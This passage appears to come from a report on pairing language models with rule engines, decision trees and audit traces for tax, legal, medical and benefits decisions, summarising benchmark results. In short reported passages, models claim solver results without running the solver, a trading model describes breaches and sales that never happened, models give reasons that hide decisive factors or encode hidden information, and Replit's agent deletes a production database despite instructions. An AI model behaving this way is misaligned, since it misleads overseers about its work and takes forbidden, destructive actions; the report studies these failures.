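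Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two methods agreed. When they required GPT-4.1's own calculation to match the result from the hand-coded rules, there were no wrong answers, but 53 of the 100 cases went unanswered.

SARA is public, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) found signs that many had. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, could usually pick out the original wording of a case from a set of paraphrases. The researchers therefore changed the numbers in the rules and the cases, or reworded the case where no calculation was needed. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve models, alone and with hand-coded rules.

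| Question | Alone, original | Alone, changed | With rules, original | With rules, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much tax is due? | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes or no, calculation needed | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes or no, no calculation | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

The engine helps most with arithmetic and makes results less sensitive to changed numbers. The averages somewhat overstate its benefit because they include weak models such as GPT-4o, whose accuracy on tax amounts rose from 10% to 82%. Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 81% to 88%, and on the changed cases it lost about as much accuracy with the rules as without them. The changed yes-or-no questions may also be unusually hard for a model without the engine, since the wrong amounts in them are off by only 1% to 5%.

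On questions that required no calculation, the models did better without the rule engine. To use the engine, a model has to describe the case in the fixed vocabulary of the rules, and it may lose a detail it could have used when reading the text directly.

### When the model also writes the rules

In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), the model has to translate the rules as well as the facts for every case. The cases were selected for difficulty and cover taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Results vary widely by subject. On baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 6% of the time when it answered directly and 86% when it wrote a Prolog program after seeing worked examples. On tax amounts, writing a program cut its accuracy from 41% to 22%. Many of the programs ran without error but returned a wrong answer.

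For the immigration appeals, the model had to predict whether the US appeals office had accepted or dismissed a case. GPT-5.1 scored 72 out of 100 (an average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes) when it answered directly, and 61 to 66 when it wrote a program. With only 28 hard appeals, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the gap does not establish that writing a program was worse. A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up the statutes as they worked. This improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on the numerical tasks.

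Contracts create a further problem because lawyers rely on assumptions that the text does not state. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), a model translated a clause from a real confidentiality agreement and a statement into logic. The solver Z3 then tested whether the statement follows from the clause, meaning that the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. One clause covers information disclosed in any form. That seems to include spoken information, but the solver cannot conclude this unless someone adds that speech is a form of disclosure. By this strict standard, 71 inferences accepted in the original dataset do not follow.

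With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator, the solver's answers were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the model alone. With the other four models, the solver did worse than the model alone, mostly because the translations were incomplete and the solver could not derive conclusions that did follow. Wang and colleagues also told the models to run the solver themselves and report the result. All five sometimes reported an answer without running the solver, and the answer did not match what the solver would have returned. The program around the model should therefore run the solver and read its output directly.

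### Recent models on tax returns

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The researchers had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on returns that accountants had prepared. The forms have 1,847 cells, and some values depend on a chain of 30 calculations. Direct File, the US tax authority's filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

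Each computed cell became a separate function. To repair a program, the system ran it on a few worked returns, compared every cell with its correct value, and had the model rewrite the functions that were wrong. In ordinary self-debugging, the model instead revised the program as a whole. The table gives the share of returns for 2025 that were correct in every evaluated cell.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
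|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Model alone, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Program, first version | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Program after self-debugging | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Program after cell-by-cell repair | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |

Even recent models make many mistakes when they calculate a long tax return directly, and a program they write and test does far better. The size of the gap is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, Han and colleagues seem to have scored the models alone on 50 returns and the programs on 40. The repair method matters less. Both Claude models did better with self-debugging, but for 2024 returns GPT-6's first program scored 100% and its self-debugged program scored 86%.

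A perfect score on these returns also leaves part of the program untested, because the returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that depend on a taxpayer's circumstances. An error in a program affects every case that reaches it. In GPT-5.5's program for 2024, the function for the refund line was faulty, so every return with a refund was wrong and only 35% of all returns were correct.

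Proofs can cover the untested paths. Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells from the program that Opus 5.5 wrote and used an AI coding agent to compare them with a reference program. The agent proved that 43 were equivalent to the reference for all inputs and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of the differences were due to errors by Opus. The seventh was due to an error in the reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

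### How errors in the facts reach the decision

SARA tested whether a model can read the facts of a case correctly. The tax returns and the 225 scenarios did not, because they supplied the facts as structured data. SARA's hand-coded rules give the right answer whenever the facts are coded correctly, so GPT-5's nine wrong answers came from errors in translating the cases.

Small error rates add up when a decision needs many facts. If a decision needs ten facts and the model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is

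0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a model reads each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a rule engine that needs ten facts would receive at least one wrong fact in about 18% of cases. With twenty facts, the share rises to 33%. To get all ten facts right in 99% of cases, the model would have to read each one correctly about 99.9% of the time.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A bad scan may cause errors in several facts at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer cases. With the same 98% accuracy per fact, all ten facts could be right in as few as 80% of cases, if no two errors fall in the same case, or as many as 98%, if all ten facts are always wrong together.

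A wrong fact does not always change the decision. A mistake about the mission makes no difference for an applicant with 500 hours and a licence. But if the 60-year-old's letter also mentions an earlier suborbital flight, the model may record the wrong mission. The quotation is genuine, so it passes the check. C becomes false, the age exemption applies, and the engine classifies an unqualified applicant as meeting the requirement. A missing fact has the same effect if the engine treats unrecorded facts as false, as Prolog does by default. An engine that keeps "unknown" as a separate value can prompt for the mission instead.

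Because the rules are explicit, code can find which facts matter most in a given case by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the engine. For the 60-year-old, a lower age would not change the refusal, but a licence, a suborbital mission or 1,000 hours would each reverse it. Staff could check those three facts against the letter before sending the refusal. This check would miss cases where only a combination of errors changes the result, and it depends on the letter being accurate.

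## Decision trees with questions answered by a language model

A rule engine needs typed facts, but a decision tree can work directly from text if a language model answers the tree's questions. Suppose an airline's tree begins with "Is the traveller asking to cancel?" and an email reads, "After what happened in Lisbon I am not getting on that plane." Code sends the model the email and that one question, follows the branch for the model's answer, and then sends the next question with the same email.

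Experts write some trees, such as the flowcharts that medical associations publish as guidelines. A program can also learn a tree from cases whose right answers are already known. The standard method for this, CART, dates from 1984 and needs data in columns. It tries every possible threshold, such as "age is at most 59", and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Free text has no columns, so developers usually count words, which produces questions such as how often "nasal" occurs. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Classification Tree, which learns questions in plain English.

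### How ACT learns its questions

ACT needs a set of texts with two possible labels, positive and negative. It builds each node as follows:

1. It starts from a neutral question, which asks whether the example belongs to "the positive class" without explaining what that class is.
2. The model answers the question for every training case. The yes cases go to one group and the no cases to the other.
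3. Code calculates how mixed the labels in the two groups are.
4. For each group, the model compares up to 50 correctly sorted cases with up to 50 misrouted ones and describes in writing what sets them apart. A positive case counts as correctly sorted if the answer was yes.
5. TextGrad, a method that uses a language model to edit prompts, turns this feedback into an instruction and then into a revised question.
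6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, usually 10 or 20 times, and ACT keeps the question that left the least mixing.
7. The whole procedure then starts again within each group. It stops when a group has only one label, becomes too small or reaches the maximum depth.
8. Each final group becomes a leaf, which takes the label that most of its training cases have.

The questions must allow a yes-or-no answer, contain no more than two uses of "and" or "or", and avoid vague words such as "might".

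The score in step 3 is the Gini impurity, which CART also uses. For a group of cases D,

Gini(D) = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group that has label k. It equals the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, putting the first one back, have different labels. A group with a single label scores 0, and an even mix of two labels scores 0.5, the maximum for two classes.

Take 100 cases, half of them positive. Their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. A question splits them into 60 yes cases, of which 45 are positive, and 40 no cases, of which 5 are positive:

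- Yes group: 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375
- No group: 1 − 0.125² − 0.875² = 0.21875

The score for the question weights each group by its size:

(60/100 × 0.375) + (40/100 × 0.21875) = 0.3125

The question has therefore reduced the impurity from 0.5 to 0.3125. Another question that scored 0.25 would replace it.

Grari and colleagues show how a question changed during training on descriptions of patients with tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis. The neutral question scored 0.495, hardly better than no split. The feedback pointed to severe symptoms among the misrouted tuberculosis cases, so the next version asked about "severe systemic symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever" and scored 0.470. The one after that asked only about coughing up blood and scored 0.468. Even a medically sensible question can leave the groups very mixed, so the nodes below it must separate the patients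 further.

### ACT's accuracy

The other four datasets contained emails that might be spam, prompts that might be attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules ("jailbreaks"), profiles of bank customers who might leave, and film reviews. All but the jailbreak set had 600 training cases and 600 test cases. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a method uses a language model in the decision or to tag the text, the figure is an average over four small models. BERT is an older kind of language model that developers train to output a label directly.

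| Method | Tuberculosis | Spam | Jailbreaks | Bank customers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons, then answers | 62.3 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 49.8 | 94.1 |
| Model with selected worked examples (DSPy) | 65.1 | 97.2 | 90.4 | 54.1 | 95.2 |
| Model with an optimised prompt (TextGrad) | 64.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 | 53.4 | 94.7 |
| Model tags concepts, CART builds the tree | 64.7 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
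| CART on word counts | 78.8 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| If-then rules on word counts (RuleFit) | 80.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
| ACT | 72.8 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 65.2 | 95.1 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 71.7 | 90.2 |

These are ACT's best results among the settings in the main comparison. The trees were up to three questions deep for spam and film reviews and up to four for the rest. In the four-level tuberculosis trees, a case went through about three questions on average.

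The comparison with the first row favours ACT, because ACT learned from hundreds of labelled cases and the model in that row saw none. DSPy and TextGrad also learned from labelled cases, and ACT beat them by about five points on average. Most of that advantage came from the tuberculosis and bank data. The tree did not improve results on film reviews, where the models could already recognise a favourable review.

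The tuberculosis column is the most relevant to high-stakes decisions, and ACT was less accurate there than both methods that only count words. Stronger models narrow this gap. With three-level trees, ACT's accuracy on these cases rose from 67% with GPT-4.1 Nano to 82% with the full GPT-4.1, while having the model reason and answer directly gave 61% to 63%. Those models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better. BERT's 90% suggests that the descriptions held much information the trees did not use, though BERT gives no readable path. The word-count trees do give a path, but some of their nodes test for words such as "our" and "any", which explain very little to a patient or a doctor.

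### Following an expert's tree node by node

Some nodes in an expert tree need no language model. *MedGuideX* (2026) represents guideline recommendations as trees with conditions such as "age ≥ 65", which code can test if the patient's age is on record. A condition such as "severe symptoms" requires a person or a language model to interpret what the patient wrote.

Sword Health, a company that treats pain through online programmes, has tested how best to give such a tree to a model. Its triage tree has 449 nodes and is up to 19 levels deep. Written out in full, it takes up about 120,000 tokens. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Arbor*, describe a system that stores the tree as a list of connections and handles each message from a patient in these steps:

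1. Code looks up the current node and the branches that leave it, on average about two.
2. The model receives the conversation, the question at that node and those branches. It chooses a branch or answers "stay" if it needs more information.
3. If it chose a branch, code moves to the next node and repeats the process, so one informative message can answer several questions.
4. Once the model answers "stay", or the path reaches a leaf, a separate call to a model writes the reply to the patient.

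Before the tree goes into use, code checks it for nodes that no path reaches, branches that lead nowhere and loops without an exit.

Silva and colleagues compared Arbor with the same models given the entire tree in the prompt and told to track their own position in it. The test used 174 turns from 20 real written conversations between clinicians and patients, with the correct next node marked by hand. The table shows the share of turns that ended at that node, averaged over five runs.

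| Model | Whole tree in the prompt | One node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 63% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15% | 67% |
| Average of all ten configurations | 59% | 88% |

Much of the average gain of 29 points came from models that handled the long prompt poorly. The best two models gained seven or eight points, and the newest models would probably gain less. The average cost per turn fell from 16.6 cents to 1.2 cents, and this saving should last longer, because a model with the whole tree in its prompt has to process the tree again at every turn. Three physical therapists rated the replies from the two systems about equally good when both had reached the right node.

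Most of the models levelled off at about 91% accuracy. Some of the remaining errors may be harmless, since Silva and colleagues counted a request for clarification as wrong whenever the marked path moved on. But the conversations averaged nearly nine turns, and if errors were independent, 91% accuracy at each turn would leave fewer than half of the conversations free of errors.

Both systems in that test had the tree, so neither answered freely. *MedGUIDE* (2025) compared the same model with and without a guideline's decision tree in its prompt. For Meditron-70B, an older medical model, the tree raised a weighted accuracy score from 0.230 to 0.462. The two gains come from different tasks, so they cannot simply be added together.

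Newer models also struggle when they have a guideline but must work out the path for themselves. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 turn 2,274 guidelines into trees and write a patient case for each path. They then gave 16 other models a guideline's text and a case, and asked for the steps and the decision. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, reached the right decision in 75.8% of the test cases. When the models had to get the facts by asking the patient one question at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 45.4%.

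Models sometimes reached the right decision without following the guideline. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 got the correct outcome after skipping some steps and reversing others. GPT-5.4's steps matched the guidelines most closely when it had the full case, but it chose the right outcome less often than Sonnet (63% against 75%). *SOP-Maze* (2025) found that models also skipped intermediate steps in business procedures, because they wrongly treated the conditions for later steps as met.

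### What the path guarantees

When code moves from node to node, the model's answers determine the outcome, so the model cannot choose emergency care first and then find reasons for it. The blood cancer agent in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* lacks this guarantee because no code moves it through the tree. It gets a complete treatment flowchart in its prompt and reports which nodes it used. The report helps a doctor check the recommendation, but the model may not have followed the path it describes.

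The tree does not explain the model's answers. A path may record that a patient has "severe systemic symptoms", but not which symptom led to that answer or how severe it had to be. Arbor also has the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a branch. This helps people investigate errors, but the explanation comes from the same model and may be mistaken too.

The tree therefore constrains the model more when its questions are narrower. If the tree had only one node, ACT's neutral starting question with the class named, the model's answer would be the whole decision. A question about coughing up blood leaves the model much less to decide, and a person can check the answer against the text.

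Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, show how much accuracy depends on the kind of question. They had GPT-4o follow guidelines for headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer by answering yes or no at each node. If a diagnosis required two of three features, for example, the model judged each feature separately and code counted them. Each of the 323 invented patient notes had one correct pathway. F1, averaged over the pathways, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, where many nodes compare a blood test with a threshold, and 0.72 for back pain, where the model had trouble working out how long the pain had lasted. It was 0.44 for headache, which depends on patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

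Deng and colleagues stress that the system never missed a patient who needed a referral, but every back pain case and all but five of the prostate cases needed one, so a program that referred everybody would have done nearly as well. Judging by its precision of 82%, the system referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who needed no referral.

### Errors caused by an early wrong branch

Many of those headache errors began near the top of the tree. The guideline checks for emergencies first, and the model often mishandled negative findings such as "denies neurological deficits". If it wrongly answers yes to a question about such deficits, the path ends in an urgent referral and never reaches the later questions about migraine. Deng and colleagues found that the system tended to stop in fewer steps than the correct path required. They regard this as a cautious bias, which it is in a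 tree that checks for emergencies first. In a tree that began by screening out people who don't qualify for a benefit, stopping early would produce wrongful refusals.

An error at one node does more damage when more of the tree lies below it. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions that change as a conversation goes on, reflects this in its scoring. It counts a decision as wrong if the model takes the wrong route, even if the model answers every question on the correct branch properly, and it does not penalize wrong answers on branches that the case never enters.

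The most serious mistake can be choosing the wrong decision tree, before any question is asked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, converted 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association handbook into a chatbot for patients. It handled simulated replies at the nodes acceptably 99.1% of the time. But it picked the right flowchart from a patient's opening statement in only 84.7% of cases, often because related complaints such as chest pain and shortness of breath appeared together. A patient on the wrong chart can answer every question truthfully and still get the wrong advice, and the system cannot detect or recover from the error. The right chart was among the three closest matches 95.3% of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients all three.

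Arbor has a related weakness because it only moves forward. If a patient corrects an earlier answer, the system cannot return to the node for that question unless the tree's author has added a branch back to it. Silva and colleagues list built-in backtracking and sending uncertain choices to a person as future work.

A program can also avoid committing to one branch too early if the model gives probabilities. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gives an arithmetic example that fits an airline. Suppose a message has a 55% chance of being about refunds and a 45% chance of being about baggage. Within refunds, the likeliest specific request has a probability of 51%; within baggage, it has 90%. A tree that follows the likelier branch ends up in refunds, but multiplying along each path favours baggage:

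- Refunds: 0.55 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28
- Baggage: 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41

To do this, the program has to ask the questions on every branch, which takes more computation, and the result depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Joy tried it with two specialised classification models, Jev and Laya, on 1,000 customer requests of 150 kinds. Compared with choosing among all 150 at once, combining the two stages lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Breaking a decision into smaller questions can evidently lower accuracy as well as raise it, so a developer has to test it with the model that will answer them.

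### How stable the answers are

If a small change in wording changes an answer, two similar patients may take different branches. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of patients' wording with 37,200 simulated replies in five styles: brief, detailed, hedged, undecided and off-topic. The share of replies that led the chatbot to an unacceptable step ranged from 0.3% for hedged replies to 1.9% for brief ones. The rate for hedged replies was low mainly because the chatbot treated about three quarters of them as uncertain, which means it asks the patient to confirm. Liu and colleagues counted this as acceptable even when the chatbot's tentative reading was wrong.

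The wording of the question also matters, although the evidence is less direct. Grari and colleagues did not test whether a paraphrase of a learned question would sort the cases the same way. Joy came closer by asking for the same information in two forms. The models first chose among broad categories, then among all the specific labels, and Joy added up the probabilities of the labels in each category. These totals should match the probabilities from the first choice, but on average, between 22% and 35% of Jev's probability, depending on the dataset, and between 42% and 69% of Laya's would have had to move to another category to make them agree. Since the list of choices changed along with the instructions, wording alone may not explain the whole difference.

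Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) found in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* that chatbots' answers to questions about a dental guideline were stable over a short period. However, telling a chatbot to answer in a professional role changed the balance between wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no, and the direction of the change differed between models. In a decision tree, such a change could send many patients down the same wrong branch even though the tree is unchanged, and repeating an identical question would not reveal the problem.

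### Evidence that no question asks about

A tree can use only the information its questions cover. Grari and colleagues compared the symptoms in ACT's tuberculosis questions with lists from medical sources, including the World Health Organization. Five symptoms appeared in both, including fever, weight loss and coughing up blood. ACT had no questions about chest pain, headache, increased sweating or loss of appetite. A patient's description of these four symptoms would not affect the result unless it influenced the model's answer to a broader question.

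The symptoms may be missing because the training data contained only tuberculosis and allergic sinusitis. A symptom that is equally common in both does not reduce impurity, so ACT has no basis for choosing a question about it, however important it is in a clinic that treats other diseases. The labels are limited in the same way, so the tree would classify a patient with pneumonia only as having tuberculosis or not having it.

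Trees written by experts can also leave things out, but their authors can plan for this. The chatbot by Liu and colleagues can answer that no flowchart fits and tell the patient to seek medical attention. Once it has chosen a chart, though, it asks only that chart's yes-or-no questions, and the chart has no branch for a worrying detail that the patient adds along the way.

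## What a record of applied rules can and cannot show

When someone appeals against a refusal, the agency has to show how it reached the decision, perhaps months later and after the rules have changed. The path through a decision tree shows which answer the model gave to each question, but not whether the answer was true. A rule engine's trace can record much more, but it has the same limit.

### A trace for one benefits decision

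Take an invented winter heating grant. A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most $1,800, or at most $2,200 if anyone in it is 75 or older. A language model reads the applicant's documents and a rule engine decides. The trace of one refusal could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Letter of 3 November; pension statement for October | Applicant |
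| Extracted facts, with source passages | Monthly income: $2,050 ("Total paid in October: $2,050"). Age of oldest member: 71 ("I turned 71 in May") | Language model |
| Rule version | Heating grant rules, version 12 | Agency |
| Rules applied | Rule 2: the limit is $1,800 if the oldest member is under 75. Rule 4: refuse if income is above the limit | Rule engine |
| Result | Refused | Rule engine |
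| Action taken | Refusal letter sent on 6 November | Program that runs the agent |

An auditor can use the last column to see which entries might change if the program ran again. In *NormCode*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) build this division into a language for multi-step AI workflows. The language separates steps in which a model interprets something from steps in which code only moves data, and it stores exactly what each step received. They tested it on adding numbers and on running its own compiler, so they have not shown that it helps auditors find errors.

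The engine's result and the action that follows need separate entries because they can differ. For example, the engine may approve a grant, but the payment call may then fail. The program should record the payment system's response, since the model may report a payment that never went through.

### Replaying the decision

If F stands for the recorded facts and E₁₂ for the engine running version 12 of the rules, then

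result = E₁₂(F)

Running version 12 on the same facts must therefore give "refused" again. If it doesn't, someone has altered the record, or the engine used something missing from the trace. The date is easy to forget. A rule that calculates a person's age from today's date will give a different answer next year unless the record includes the date of the decision. The agency also has to keep its old rule versions and the software that ran them.

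Replay starts from the stored facts rather than the letter, because the model might extract different facts if it read the letter again, especially after an update. A second reading is a useful check on the first, but it can't prove what the engine did in November. Developers also use replay to test new rules on old cases, as NOMOS does.

An auditor will want to know whether the agency applied its rule, whether the facts were true, and whether the rule was right. Replaying the decision answers the first question. The recorded income is above the recorded limit, so rule 4 requires a refusal.

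Suppose, though, that the applicant's letter later says, "My mother, who is 78, has the back bedroom." The limit should have been $2,200, and the household qualifies. Replaying the rules will produce the same refusal every time because the replay uses the wrong age. But the trace shows which sentence the model relied on, so a caseworker who opens the letter can see what the model missed, correct the age and run the rules again. If the applicant had lied about the mother, the trace would not reveal it, and someone would have to check another record.

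The rule may also be wrong. For example, the law may refer to average income over three months, while version 12 uses only the latest month. Replaying a decision made under version 12 would give the same result, so it would not reveal the error. Since each trace lists the rules applied, a lawyer can compare them with the law, and the agency can find everyone who was turned down under rule 4. The agency would then have to collect the missing months of income before deciding those cases again.

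### Reasons that a model gives for itself

An agency without a rule engine could ask the model to explain the refusal. The explanation might look much like the trace, with the same income and limit. But the model generates it as text, and there is no guarantee that it describes what produced the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write at length to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that a reader won't notice. No single test detects all three, and none of the leading developers reports a full set of tests.

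In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in the reasons it gives. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read a sample of applications and proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. It then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted decisions more than chance would explain and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

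In one pair, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, Sonnet approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The hidden effects in the study ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some may be partly due to other differences between the two versions, although Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed factors to limit this.

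A rule engine cannot use religion if its fact store has no entry for it. Religion could still affect the decision by influencing how the model reads the income or the debts, but an auditor can check those values against the documents.

Another way to test written reasoning is to delete parts of it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes such a test on 16 models. For most general-purpose models, removing a step rarely changed the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step was false, because the model may be able to redo a missing step silently. It does suggest that the model could have reached the answer without the step.

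Stated reasons are still worth something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

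score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, so its own explanations seem to contain some information about what drove the decision. A rule engine's trace, together with its rules, would score 100%, because anyone can run the rules on the next set of facts.

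However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

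The newest models are not clearly better. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, though less of it in its more powerful models.

### Obeying rules and explaining them

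A model can also follow rules well and explain them badly. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured rule-following and explanation separately. For 30 days in April and May 2026, five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies at live prices with $10,000 of simulated money, making decisions every four hours. The hard rules included limiting each asset to 15% of the account and keeping at least 10% in cash. The softer preferences included avoiding very small trades. The models had to list the rules they had checked and explain how they resolved any conflicts.

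Code checked the trades. Another language model, which could see the code's findings, graded each explanation on whether it identified the right rules and handled conflicts properly. The maximum grade was 1.

| Model | Rounds with no hard rule broken | Grade for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.68 |
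| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 0.51 |

DeepSeek obeyed the hard rules almost as often as Gemini did. But its explanations got a lower grade than those of GPT-5.4, which broke a hard rule in nearly a third of its rounds. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, both also ranked DeepSeek's explanations below GPT-5.4's. The grades are less dependable than this ranking, since Gemini's fell from 0.88 to 0.65 with the strictest grader.

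On 2 May, DeepSeek bought and sold over thirty turns without breaking a rule or mentioning one. On 19 April, it gave a much more thorough explanation, listing the rules by number, reporting that two holdings had passed the 15% limit, and describing the sales it had made to correct this. But DeepSeek was wrong about its own holdings. The code found no such breach, so there was nothing for the sales to correct.

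On 5 May, GPT-5.4 made an arithmetic mistake. It wrote that a holding stood at 13.66% of the account and that adding $600 would keep it below 15%. The account was worth roughly $10,000, and the code calculated that the holding would reach 19.44%. A careful reader could catch this error from the explanation alone. DeepSeek's explanation was consistent and used the right rules, so a reader would need the account records to catch its error.

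### What agents' logs preserve

Even an accurate record is incomplete if the software does not store the information needed to reconstruct a decision. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined sample logs in six common formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used a program to classify how much of each decision an investigator could reconstruct. The table counts the formats.

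| What an investigator wants to know | Fully recoverable | Partly | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| What input it had | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Who was operating it | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What it had authority to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Which policy applied | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What changed as a result | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| How the model reasoned | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For rules, the most important gap concerns the policy. The log in Amazon's sample includes the name of an active policy, "refund-policy-v3", which was enough for the policy to count as fully recoverable. But the name does not show which clause decided the case, so even the three successful formats may show less than the heating grant's trace.

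Solozobov also classified the public record of a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to make changes. An outsider can establish what the agent did and for whom, but not what authority or policy it was acting under. Replit's internal logs may contain more detail.

This small pilot used one hand-made sample per format, and its only annotator was Solozobov, who also wrote the classification program. The counts describe only these samples, not what the products can do, because a developer can add fields for the policy version and the applied rules to any log.

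### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide whether they can get public benefits, to record events automatically while they operate. The companies or agencies responsible for these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not specifically require a list of the rules applied in each case.

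These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The National Law Review names credit assessment and employment among the uses affected.

The Act also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date for this right, which has not been postponed. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027.

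A rule engine may not count as an AI system under the EU AI Act if people wrote all its rules, because the preamble excludes systems that only execute such rules. Adding a language model to read the documents would probably bring the combined system under the Act. EU data protection law already applies to many automated decisions, whatever the technology. In February 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data. A complex formula is not enough, and a raw trace might fail for the same reason.

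Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing "internal standards" or a low score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

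A trace of the applied rules can directly supply the reasons a lender gives for its decision. Copying those reasons from a language model's explanation is riskier. If a sentence about religion changed the decision but the lender's letter cites debt, the lender has given the wrong reason for a decision made on illegal grounds.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas used explicit rules to allocate home care, but the people whose care depended on those rules could not see them. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people at home. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using a classification tree to make that decision instead.

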